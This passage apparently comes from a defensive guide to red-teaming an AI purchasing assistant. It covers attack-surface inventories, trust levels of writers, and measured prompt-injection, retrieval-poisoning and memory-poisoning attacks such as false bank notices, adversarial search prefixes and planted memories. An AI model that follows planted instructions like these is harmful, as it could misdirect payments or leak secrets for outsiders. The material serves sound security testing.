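The combined share of binaries is slightly too high, since 40.2 and 7.1 add up to only 47.3, but this hardly affects the result. On average, a binary in the crash data had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as one outside it. No single source of traces came close to the combined result, so a red team has good reason to record different departments and kinds of task.

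The method still missed 5.4 percent of the known vulnerabilities. It also left out third-party code and any code the researchers couldn't match to a name in Microsoft's records. Theisen and colleagues had no complete list of the attack surface to compare with, so they could measure only how well the method covered flaws that people had already found.

Later work on the Firefox browser gave somewhat lower coverage. *Risk-based attack surface approximation* (Theisen, Murphy and Williams, 2017) found that the crash data covered 15.8 percent of the source files and 73.6 percent of the vulnerabilities. A random 10 percent of the crashes identified only 3 percent fewer vulnerabilities. *BP* (Theisen, Sohn and colleagues) found 85.3 percent of 271 vulnerable files in the crash data. The flaws missing from the crash data were about as severe as those in it. To the researchers' surprise, the data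 included only two of seven memory corruption flaws, a type that often causes crashes. Seven is a small sample, but the result suggests that a recording may miss even the obvious inputs.

An agent's recording is more direct evidence than a crash trace because it contains the text that the model read. But the Windows team had crashes from a very large number of computers, while the firm has one assistant and two weeks of work.

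### Estimating what is missing

Comparing the lists from configuration review and from recording can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. If nearly all do, the first catch probably included most of the population.

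Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, describe how engineers adapted this to estimate the defects remaining in software. Each inspector searches separately, and a defect that two inspectors find counts as recaptured. If the first finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the share of the second list that was already on the first should be about the share of all N defects that the first inspector found:

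m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the team splits the assistant's eight channels into individual entry points, counting an email's body and its attachments separately. Configuration review finds 20 entry points, recording finds 15, and 12 are on both lists.

- Known entry points: 20 + 15 − 12 = 23
- Estimated total: 20 × 15 / 12 = 25
- Estimated missing: 25 − 23 = 2

The team has to match the lists carefully. If the configuration and the recording use different names for the same input and the team counts it as two inputs, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

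The formula unrealistically assumes that every entry point is equally easy to find and that finding one in one pass doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Both passes will find the mailbox, and both may miss an obscure log that the assistant reads only after a rare failure. Suppose the assistant really has 35 entry points, of which 10 are invisible to both passes. If configuration review finds 80 percent of the other 25, and recording independently finds 60 percent, the lists will contain 20 and 15 entries with 12 in common, for a total of 23 different entry points. The formula again gives an estimate of 25, because the 10 invisible entry points don't affect any of the numbers in it. The estimate implies that the team has missed 2 entry points, when it has missed 12.

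The estimate can also be too high. Configuration review is good at finding connectors that the assistant seldom uses, and recording is good at finding error messages. If the passes find different entries in this way, their lists overlap less, which raises the estimate.

In practice, the method has usually underestimated the total. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of it on requirements documents that NASA staff had inspected and whose defects were known. Most estimates were too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions had a median error between 5 and 16 percent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute underestimates to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet.

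A red team with two lists is therefore in the weakest position. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a range instead of a single number. For the assistant, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 23 to 32 entry points. That range allows for chance but not for the tendency of both lists to miss the same entry points, so 35 would still be outside it.

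More lists would help, especially if they come from different methods. Two people who review the configuration separately would probably overlook many of the same things. Someone who reads the harness's source code has a better chance of finding an input that neither the configuration nor the recording shows.

The team could also ask a colleague to add a few obscure inputs secretly, then see how many it finds in its passes. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a similar test for software defects in 1972. Briand and colleagues report the later objection that artificial defects are much easier to find than real ones, so a good score would prove little. A bad score or a high estimate of what is missing would still be a reason to keep looking, but a low estimate is not a good reason to stop.

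### The open web and changing tools

A red team can't list every page that an agent might read if the agent can open any web page. But it can group the pages, as it would the documents on the shared drive, into classes that reach the model by the same route and in the same form. For the assistant's web searches, these might be the extracts on the results page, product descriptions, customer reviews, downloaded documents, text in images and error pages. New classes of this kind seldom appear, even though the web gains new pages every second.

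*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) takes this idea much further. It traces outside content through various applications built on language models and sorts its many routes into four kinds of input: content from the user, outside data, a mixture of the two, and an input that is empty before the attack. The study uses these groups to create training examples for a defense. They are too broad for a red team, which would have to put mail, web pages and the supplier portal in the same group, but they show that an endless supply of text can arrive through a small number of routes.

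The team can keep recording what the agent reads until new tasks stop adding classes to the list. This rule is borrowed from Moshtari and colleagues, who stopped analyzing a type of software vulnerability once further reports on it gave them no new concepts. By the earlier formula, if 300 tasks in a row add nothing, any particular class that appears in at least 1 percent of tasks would probably have turned up by then. Rarer classes may still be missing, and an attacker may be able to make the assistant read one, for example by sending a file that causes an unusual error.

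The inventory also goes out of date. *Advanced Metrics for Risk-Based Attack Surface Approximation*, by Theisen and Williams, compared nine million crashes from Windows 8 with nine million from Windows 8.1 and found that the measured attack surface changed over time. An agent can change much faster, since some tool servers can alter their list of tools during a conversation. The firm should repeat the configuration review whenever it adds a connector, changes permissions or updates the harness, and then record a new sample of tasks.

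The team can automate part of this by leaving the gateway in place. A simple program can compare the tool descriptions in each request with the versions the team has reviewed and report any differences, along with the first result from any tool that isn't in the inventory. But the program won't detect when a tool already in the inventory starts returning text from a new place, such as a drive search that now includes a folder shared with suppliers, so the team still has to trace a sample of passages by hand.

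## Who can write to each channel?

The purchasing assistant's inventory needs another column that lists who can write to each channel. Its entries for incoming mail and the shared drive look much alike, because text from both reaches the model as tool results when every tool is available. But anyone can email the firm, while only people with a staff account can save a file to the drive.

The simplest version of this column records whether any outsider could write to the channel, yes or no. For the tests in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent tasks and planted text only in places that any malicious outsider could reasonably reach. That rule is sensible for testing a model, because many firms will use the model in different ways. But a firm that applied it to the purchasing assistant would never test a message from a dishonest supplier or a file from a dishonest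 employee.

### Classes of writer

A more useful column sorts writers into classes, from the widest to the narrowest.

| Level | Writers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone, anonymously | A stranger who sends mail from a throwaway address |
| 1 | Anyone with a free account | A reviewer on a shop's website |
| 2 | Known correspondents | Someone who has exchanged mail with the firm before |
| 3 | Suppliers | A company with a contract and a portal login |
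| 4 | Employees | An office manager who saves a file to the drive |
| 5 | Administrators | The staff who configure the assistant, and the companies that supply its tools |
| None | The agent itself | The assistant, when it saves a note |

The levels rank how much the firm trusts each class. The agent is the smallest class, with one member, but it has no level of its own because it writes its notes from text that others wrote.

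Requiring a free account keeps out fewer attackers than one might expect. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for hidden text that attacks other people's agents. They found 43 such attacks in issues (public bug reports and requests) and proposed code changes. For 35 of them, the author's account still existed. At the time of the attack, half of these accounts were at least 2.8 years old and only two were less than a month old, so a rule against new accounts would have stopped very few of these attacks.

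### Finding the least trusted writer

A red team can work out the level of each channel in three steps.

1. It reads the access rules. For each channel, it looks up who can create, edit or send content, including through default settings and shared links. It then tries to write from an account with no special rights, because settings don't always work as their descriptions suggest.
2. It follows text from one channel to another. Employees save attachments to the drive and paste mail into their requests, and the assistant summarizes web pages into its memory.
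3. It gives each channel the level of the least trusted writer whose text can get there by any route.

The third step amounts to a small calculation:

level of a channel = the lowest of (the level of its direct writers, the levels of all channels that feed it)

The team repeats this for every channel until no level changes. For the purchasing assistant, the results are as follows.

| Channel | Direct writers | Least trusted writer by any route | How the text gets there |
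|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | Employees (4) | Anyone (0) | An employee pastes in a stranger's mail |
| Incoming mail | Anyone (0) | Anyone (0) | Directly |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone (0) | Anyone (0) | Directly |
| Shared drive | Employees (4) | Anyone (0) | An employee saves an attachment |
| Web search results | Anyone with a free account (1) | Anyone with a free account (1) | Directly |
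| Supplier portal | Suppliers (3) | Suppliers (3) | Directly |
| Tool descriptions | Administrators (5) | Administrators (5) | Directly |
| Its own memory | The agent | Anyone (0) | The assistant saves a note about a mail |

Anonymous strangers can write directly to two of the eight channels, but their text can reach five.

Real systems have indirect routes like these. One of the GitHub attacks took place in a small project where a bot turns users' requests on the chat service Discord into GitHub issues, which the owner's coding agent then carries out. A user asked for a new command and added a secret instruction to award that user a million points. GitHub listed the project's own bot as the issue's author. The owner could not have learned from the access rules for issues that any user of the bot could write one.

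Outsiders can write to the user request channel, even though it looks like the safest one. In February 2026, Microsoft described buttons on company websites labeled "Summarize with AI" that open the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request includes both a prompt for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives all of this as if the user had typed it. If the purchasing assistant's chat window accepts such links, one click by an employee is enough for an outsider to send it a request with that employee's authority.

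Employees can also affect each other's tasks through the assistant's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, without access to the memory store. Anyone who can ask the agent questions may therefore be able to write to its memory. In tests by MINJA's developers, more than 95 percent of attempts planted the record and more than 70 percent achieved the attacker's goal, though a later paper noted that they had tested it under idealized conditions.

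The rule is pessimistic, and applying it to whole channels can put nearly everything at level 0. The team can avoid this by splitting a channel into parts that have different writers. For instance, the drive's folder of purchasing rules stays at level 4 if only two employees can edit it and neither copies in outside text. The team should also keep the column for direct writers, because most indirect routes depend on an employee or the assistant passing the text along, which an attacker can't count on.

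### Biba, CaMeL and FIDES

The idea of taking the lowest level is much older than language models. Kenneth Biba of MITRE set it out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report on keeping unreliable data from corrupting important data. Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under the strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. A more lenient policy, called low-water-mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its level when it does:

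new level of the program = the lower of (its old level, the level of the data it read)

Neither policy suits the purchasing assistant as it stands. If preparing a payment requires level 4, the assistant could never read its mail under the strict policy. Under the low-water-mark policy, it could read mail, but it would then drop to level 0 and could not prepare a payment for the rest of the task. It read mail in 260 of the 400 recorded tasks, so it would become unable to prepare payments in at least 65 percent of them, including nearly every task that involves an invoice.

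Two agent designs from 2025 avoid this by labeling each piece of data separately and keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, the harness can store an untrusted tool result in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a second model, which has no tools, answer a narrow question about them. If the planning model reads the contents, its own label drops, much as in Biba's lenient policy. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the firm's rules.

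In CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, one model writes a short program from the user's request before any outside text arrives. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as account numbers from mail and documents. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks both before calling a tool.

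Either design could stop the false bank notice. When the office manager asks the assistant to pay the latest paper invoice, the account number from the notice is labeled as coming from outside mail. If the firm allows payments only to account numbers from its own supplier list, the software blocks the payment, however convincing the notice was.

This works only if the labels are right when text enters the system, and those labels come from the table of writers. Suppose the firm labels everything on the drive as written by employees and accepts account numbers from there. An employee who saves the false notice to the drive then raises it from level 0 to level 4.

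The same problem affects software projects that coordinate their agents through hidden notes in public discussions. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type an identical note. Nakibly and Babo found no attacks that had done this, but they advise projects to check who wrote a note before acting on it, and to remove hidden text written by outsiders while keeping their own.

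Author labels can be wrong as well. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or proposed change, under the name of the person who opens it. Of the 13,141 items that Nakibly and Babo's classifiers picked out, 60 percent contained only hidden text from such templates. If Nakibly and Babo hadn't checked the templates, they would have blamed thousands of contributors for text the projects had written.

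Labels also show where a claim came from but not whether it is true. A resume, for example, is supplied by the person being judged. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested defenses on artificial resumes with concealed instructions. Keeping the resume's text in a separate channel stopped every attack, while a full set of filters without this separation let 16.7 percent succeed. But *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 90 percent of hidden insertions in real resumes contained no explicit instruction, only material such as lists of skills. A screener can accept these claims as true even if it never follows instructions in a resume.

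TechRadar reports that the security company Forcepoint proposes storing each note in memory with its source, the type of source and whether a user has confirmed it. Notes about payments or bank details would get extra scrutiny wherever they came from. That would help with the false account number, since someone would have to confirm it before the assistant used it again.

### Putting a price on a write

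Once the team knows who can write to a channel, it still has to find out how easily they can do it. An older study of training data offers a good method. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noticed that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could alter a model's training data, and asked whether anyone really could. Their results concern the data a model learns from, not what an agent reads during a task, and the prices they reported are now out of date.

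The researchers began with large image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, so users have to download the images themselves. Some of the domains had since expired, and anyone who bought one could put different images at those addresses. The researchers looked up which domains were for sale and sorted them by price per image. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

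To check that people still downloaded the datasets, they bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted a download only if requests from a single internet address covered at least 90 percent of the dataset's images on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of that address's requests. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, so they harmed nobody.

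Their other attack used Wikipedia, where anyone can edit but volunteers soon remove bad edits. Many training datasets use copies of the English Wikipedia that its operators made twice a month, going through the articles in a predictable order. The researchers could predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. They took removal times from 18 months of edit records instead of vandalizing pages, and found that about a third of removals took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker who edited articles shortly before they were copied could have got false text into 6.5 percent of the articles in the copy, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit.

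A red team can use the same approach for an agent. Before planting anything, it can look up prices and check existing logs to see how long text lasts. The Wikipedia result also suggests that good moderators may not protect a channel if an attacker can predict when the agent will read it. If the assistant searches for paper prices every Monday at nine, a false product review posted five minutes earlier needs to stay up for only a few minutes, provided the assistant retrieves it.

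Expired domains matter to the purchasing assistant because whoever buys one can also send mail from its addresses. In the payment attack tree, checking senders' addresses raised the cost of the mail attack to $2,000, since the attacker had to take over a supplier's mailbox. But suppose a supplier has changed its name and let its old domain lapse, and the firm still has the old address on its list. An attacker who buys the domain for $15 can send mail that passes the address check, and the attack costs $100 + $15 + $400 = $515, which is less than the $900 web page attack.

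Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way and found none. An attack can be cheap and practical for years without anyone trying it, so the team also needs evidence of what people actually plant.

### Planted text in the wild

Several groups have recently searched for planted text on a large scale, where before there were only scattered examples. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) covers about half of a public copy of the web from October 2025. Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub, and Zhang and colleagues examined resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ. Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic, while Zscaler reported on individual scams.

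| Source | What they searched | What they found | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 12,075 planted instructions on 285 sites | Mostly site owners |
| Google | 2 to 3 billion pages a month | 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025; no totals | Mostly individual site owners |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million issues, code changes and comments | 43 attacks | Mostly outsiders |
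| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 resumes | Hidden insertions in about 1% | Applicants |
| Microsoft | Links in email; number not given | About 50 different requests aimed at assistants' memory | 31 companies |
| Zscaler | Not given | Two scams | Fraudsters |

Khodayari and colleagues combined the planted instructions from their main search of the open web with cases from two other search services, and only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract data. Far more tried to disrupt AI systems, keep them from reusing content or expose them as bots. Site owners had planted 80.6 percent of the cases in the main search. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, the technical information sent with a page, which an agent doesn't see if it reads only the page's text.

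The attacks on GitHub were rarer but more targeted. Nineteen of the 43 were attempts to steal passwords or other secrets from an agent. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's configuration. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models. Four never complied, but the fifth, a small, fast model, carried out eight at least partly. The search covered only hidden text, so it missed any attacks in visible text.

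Microsoft's report is the best evidence of attempts to write to assistants' memory. The companies behind the 50 or so requests were all legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries, and free tools can generate the links that carry such requests. The report doesn't give the total number of links examined, so nobody can calculate what share of them carried a request. It also doesn't show how often the requests changed an assistant's memory, which Microsoft notes varied between assistants and over time.

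Zscaler's evidence is narrower but closer to the purchasing assistant's work. One fake page of software documentation contained instructions for agents to buy a $3 license, and the same attacker had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites. In Zscaler's own test, where the agent had no spending limit, 4 of 26 models paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in amounts larger than the $3 price, so there is no evidence that a real agent bought the license.

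When Nakibly and Babo rechecked the 43 GitHub attacks on November 10, 2026, 34 were still in place, some of them many months old. Seven of the eight deleted attacks had disappeared along with the attacker's own repositories. Only one targeted project had removed an attack. Closing an issue doesn't help, because an agent can still read its text.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of web pages where they had found planted instructions. Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already had a planted instruction then. This overstates how long such text usually lasts, because the search started from pages where it had survived. When they checked again in January 2026, about three months after the main crawl, 34 percent of the instructions they had found in ordinary page elements were gone. On Wikipedia, volunteers took no more than about five minutes to remove half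 of the bad edits they caught. Planted instructions probably last longer on websites because nobody moderates a site owner's own page.

### The assistant's writers

The team can now fill in four more columns for the assistant. The table below covers direct writes and uses invented values. M marks a value the team measured from records or settings, and J marks a judgment. Costs don't include the work of finding wording that persuades the model.

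| Channel | Possible writers | Cost of one write | How long it lasts | Can the firm identify the author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | 200 to 215 (M) | Nothing for staff, $1,500 for an outsider (J) | Until the conversation ends (M) | Yes, by login (M) |
| Incoming mail | 1 to 5 billion (J) | $10 (J) | Two years (M) | Seldom (J) |
| Calendar invitations | 1 to 5 billion (J) | $10 (J) | Until someone deletes it (M) | Seldom (J) |
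| Shared drive | 200 to 215 (M) | Nothing for staff, $1,500 for an outsider (J) | Often several years (M) | Whoever saved the file (M) |
| Web search results | Millions to billions (J) | Nothing for a review, $200 for a page the assistant will find (J) | Minutes to more than a year (J) | Seldom (J) |
| Supplier portal | 40 companies (M), 40 to 400 people (J) | Nothing for suppliers, $2,000 for an outsider (J) | Until the supplier changes it (J) | The company, but not the person (J) |
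| Tool descriptions | 5 to 50 people (J) | Nothing for the provider, unknown for others (J) | Until the next update (J) | The provider (M) |
| Its own memory | The assistant (M) | Same as the channel the text came from (J) | No time limit (M) | Not unless the harness records the source (M) |

The staff directory lists 200 people, but 215 accounts can log in, because 15 temporary workers and former employees still have access. The firm can close those accounts before it tests anything.

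Every value in the cost column is a judgment. The team could replace some of these guesses by looking up domain prices, as Carlini and colleagues did, or by paying an outside tester to get a portal account and recording how long it takes. The range for web pages is also a judgment because it comes from measurements of other sites and other kinds of text. To improve it, the team would have to monitor the review sites the assistant reads.

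The identity column is also easy to misread. The drive records who saved a file but not who wrote it, so after an attack the firm might accuse an employee who had only saved a supplier's attachment.

### One insider or a million strangers

A channel isn't necessarily more dangerous because more people can write to it. An employee who knows how the firm approves payments may be a bigger threat than a million strangers who have never heard of the firm. Web measurements give this some support. Far more people can comment on websites than own one, but Khodayari and colleagues traced 9,731 planted instructions to site owners and only 220 to comments and other user posts. The lead developer of one GitHub project hid text in its public description that told visitors' agents to buy a cryptocurrency token.

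However, outsiders were behind most of the attacks in GitHub issues and code changes. Of the 43 attacks, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project and 13 came from the repository's owner. Eleven of those 13 were identical bait that one person had left for other people's agents. The account behind the remaining attack was no longer on GitHub.

How often people try to manipulate an agent through a channel seems to depend more on their motives than on how many people can write to it. Almost anyone can submit a resume or open a GitHub issue at almost no cost, but about 10,000 per million resumes contained a hidden insertion, compared with 0.3 attacks per million GitHub items. The studies define their cases differently, since the resume study counts hidden lists of skills, which have no equivalent in the GitHub study. Counting only resumes with explicit instructions would still leave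 up to 1,000 per million. Applicants have an obvious reason to influence a resume screener, while most people who report a bug just want it fixed.

It is tempting to combine all this in one score:

expected attackers = number of writers × share of them who would attack

Suppose one in a million strangers and one in a thousand employees would attack the firm in a given year. The expected number of attackers is then 1 among a million strangers and 0.2 among 200 employees. If only one in ten million strangers would attack, the strangers' number falls to 0.1 and the employees become the greater threat. Nobody knows these shares to within a factor of ten, so the score would mostly reflect a guess.

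The team should therefore keep access, cost and motive in separate columns.

| Writer and channel | Access | Cost | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, by mail | Open to anyone | $10 | To steal a payment |
| Supplier, through the portal | Already has it | Nothing | To win more orders or get a higher price |
| Employee, through the drive | Already has it | Nothing | To steal a payment or take revenge |
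| Tool provider, through a description | Already has it | Nothing | To steer purchases toward a partner |

The team can check access and often estimate cost, but it has to use judgment about motive. Keeping the three in separate columns prevents a bad guess about motive from hiding an open channel. The firm can also update one column without redoing the others, for example when it gives suppliers permission to upload files.

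The supplier row shows why this is useful. With only forty companies, it would rank near the bottom in a count of writers, but those companies have access, pay nothing to write and gain from every extra order. The businesses in Microsoft's report had a similar motive. A supplier would therefore probably try to get the firm to make a worse purchase, a goal missing from the payment tree.

Thieves may also ask for less money than the team expects. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the scammers may have kept their requests between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If the purchasing assistant can make small purchases without approval, the team should test it with small payment requests as well as large invoices.

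## What happens between planting and action

Someone who can write to a channel still has to wait for the agent to read it. Many researchers skip the wait by inserting the attack directly into the model's input. This shows how often the model obeys, but it can make an attack look far more or far less dangerous than it is.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that save notes about their users. When a false note was already in Claude Sonnet 4.6's input during a related task, the agent acted on it 60 percent of the time. When the researchers planted the false claim in a document and let the agent decide whether to save it, only 3 percent of attempts led to the action, because Sonnet rarely saved the claim.

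Testers can also underestimate how often an attack works. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the results of an agent's tools and then gave the agent more tasks. When the agent used a memory system called Mem0, and the instructions were refined to work on it, the agent obeyed during the same task in 10 percent of runs. It obeyed during at least one later task in 40 percent of runs, because Mem0 had saved the instruction. A tester who stopped after the first task would have missed most of these later failures.

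### Six steps

The false bank notice has to get through up to six steps.

1. It survives in the mailbox until Thursday, so no filter or employee deletes it.
2. The assistant's search finds it.
3. The harness adds it to the model's input without cutting it out or summarizing it away.
4. The model prepares the wrong payment, or saves the false account number as a note.
5. If the model saved a note, the harness adds that note to the input of a later task.
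6. The note changes what the assistant does in that task.

A test that inserts the notice directly begins at step 4. A test that inserts a false note begins at step 6.

The harness determines how hard steps 2 and 5 are. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) notes that stored text has no influence until it enters the input, and distinguishes text that the harness loads by default from text that it loads only after a search or some other trigger. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and treats long-term memory as a more effective place to hide text because text there influences every later conversation. However, all text in memory has that influence only if the harness loads the whole memory each time. The purchasing assistant's notes entered the input in 210 of its 400 recorded tasks, so a false note could go unread for a while.

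Some planted items are never read. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent to its owner with canaries, which are harmless, traceable items left where the agent is likely to go. If the agent takes another route, it never reads them and the tracer learns nothing. Likewise, a red team can't count an unread plant as one the agent resisted.

Many planted instructions fail at step 4 even though the model reads them. Khodayari and colleagues tested planted instructions on a range of models, and the instructions had their intended effect in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6 percent). The rate was 4.2 percent for small models and 0.6 percent for closed commercial ones. Most of the instructions the researchers found on the web were crude, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

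### Getting past the search

Agents often search documents by meaning. Software called an embedding model turns the request and every document into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search then returns the few documents closest to the request. If it returns five, a planted document gets in when

similarity(request, planted document) > similarity(request, fifth-closest genuine document)

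Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often a search retrieves a planted document. They took 100 realistic queries for each of 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For every query, they added one planted document and checked whether it was among the first five results.

A plain attack, which told the model to ignore everything else and give a fixed answer, never appeared in the first five search results. The researchers then put a few words in front of it. To choose them, a program tried thousands of random word sequences, kept those that brought the document closest to the query, and generated similar ones for 30 rounds. With five to ten of these words (strictly, tokens), the search returned the planted document almost every time in seven of the collections. In the two hardest collections, about 15 were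 typically enough for the search to return it more than 80 percent of the time. With a commercial embedding model, finding the words cost as little as $0.21 per query.

The number of genuine documents that closely matched the query mattered, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. For the purchasing assistant, a false notice about a supplier that writes every week would compete with more genuine documents than one about a supplier that writes once a year.

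The attacker in this study can add only one document and can't see the rest of the collection, which is realistic. But the attacker also knows the query and can use the same embedding model as the target. Chang and colleagues tested how much both advantages matter. Rewording the query lowered the planted document's retrieval rate by less than 10 percentage points in most collections. A different embedding model was a bigger obstacle. Words chosen with a small Qwen model worked only 10 percent of the time on OpenAI's model, although words chosen with OpenAI's model worked 74 percent of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test searches that also match keywords or that re-sort the results with a second model.

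An attacker who writes about the right subject may not need the extra words. The plain attack never got through, but it had nothing to do with any of the queries, so a search by meaning was unlikely to return it. The false bank notice names the supplier and mentions an invoice, which is what the assistant searches for. The EchoLeak mail also covered subjects that an employee might ask about.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, give some support for this, because their planted pages were all about the subject of the query. They added pages to a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and ran 300 queries, with four kinds of planted page for each:

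- a page that repeats the important search words in its title and first sentence
- a page that opens with a summary written for the query
- a near copy of a relevant abstract
- a page with the search words hidden in its metadata

The planted page appeared in the top ten results in 94.1 percent of cases with a keyword search, 84.5 percent with a search based on which words tend to occur together, and 91.6 percent with a combination of the two. The near copies reached the top ten least often, in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the search.

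Zhou and colleagues built a filter that gives each page a risk score, based on its relevance, its signs of search manipulation and how much it reads like an instruction. With the filter on, planted pages reached the first ten results in 13.8 to 15.8 percent of cases, and the filter wrongly removed about 0.6 percent of genuine results. The attacker in this test knew roughly what users would search for but didn't adjust the pages to beat the filter. The filter had also seen all four kinds of page during its development, so a new kind might get past it more often. The test searched scientific abstracts, which lack the links, dates and publisher reputations that a web search engine can use to rank pages.

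The researchers also gave two small language models the first five results from 104 cases in which those results included the planted page. They could not confirm that either model carried out the planted instruction in any case, though they left a few answers undecided. A firm that counted only how often planted pages reached its agent would have concluded that it faced a serious risk.

### When the search succeeds and the result still changes

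Chang and colleagues also tracked their attacks from planting to action. They built email agents around the real mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron and planted one email for each of ten common questions. Then they compared the results with a test in which the attack was already in the input. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are old, but the comparison is still useful.

| Attacker's goal | Agent | Attack already in the input | Attack in a mail that the agent had to find |
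|---|---|---|---|
| Run a harmful script | One agent, GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 26% |
| Copy the attack into outgoing mail | One agent, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 46% |
| Run a harmful script | Several agents, GPT-4o | 58% | 72% |

The search raised two of the rates and lowered the one in the second row. Failed searches can't explain that drop, because the planted mail was always among the results in all three tests with the search. The extra words in the planted mail and the genuine mails around it may both have affected the model, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Each figure comes from only about 50 runs, so the smaller differences could partly be chance.

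These tests partly support inserting the attack text directly into the agent's context. If a skilled attacker can nearly always get the search to return their text, a tester loses little by assuming that it does. But the tester should then insert the whole email among the other results the search would return, because the attack text alone can produce a different outcome.

### Becoming a false memory

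Memory poisoning lets planted text remain in an agent's memory after its source is gone. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of such attacks, warns that an agent may save an outsider's instruction and then follow it as a standing rule.

Pulipaka and colleagues planted false claims about the user in 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and program code. In 500 cases the attacker wanted to influence the agent's answers, for example with a false claim that the user prefers a certain brand. In the other 200 the attacker wanted the agent to take an action, such as uploading files to an outside server. The attacker had no access to the agent's memory and took no part in later conversations.

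The researchers measured how often the agent saved the false claim, how often a later session retrieved it, and how often the retrieved claim changed what the agent did. A language model judged whether the saved claim kept the attacker's meaning and whether the agent had acted on it. The table shows the results for harmful actions when the later task was related to the claim.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
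|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

The last column is the product of the other three (for GPT-5.4, 0.810 × 0.901 × 0.863 = 0.630). Sonnet's two figures of 100 percent come from only three saved claims. The researchers also gave every model the same number of false memories, whether or not it would have saved them, to compare the later steps more fairly. Sonnet's 60 percent comes from that test.

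Across six models in the same test, agents acted on 60 to 89 percent of the retrieved claims in related tasks. The paper's abstract describes this range as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's action, but its introduction describes it as the share of memories that were retrieved. The tables show that the abstract is right, because the retrieval rate for these tasks was 94 to 98 percent.

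Attacks on the assistant's answers succeeded at all three steps 41.0 to 73.9 percent of the time in related conversations. The rate was at most 1 percent in unrelated conversations, and at most 5 percent for harmful actions in unrelated tasks. A false memory about paper suppliers will therefore have little effect when the purchasing assistant orders chairs.

Two details of the harness changed these results a great deal. The first is which model decides what to save. In some systems, a second model reads the conversation and makes this decision. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried five models in this role on the same conversations, the share of false claims saved ranged from 24.3 to 63.8 percent. The second is how many memories the harness retrieves. When a search by meaning returned the 15 closest memories, false claims aimed at the assistant's answers turned up in 34 to 44 percent of unrelated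 conversations, compared with 3 to 6 percent when it returned only five.

The researchers repeated 25 successful attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false claim 24 times. This confirms that the attacks carry over from the researchers' own setup to real products, but it doesn't show how often a new attack would work, because all 25 had worked before.

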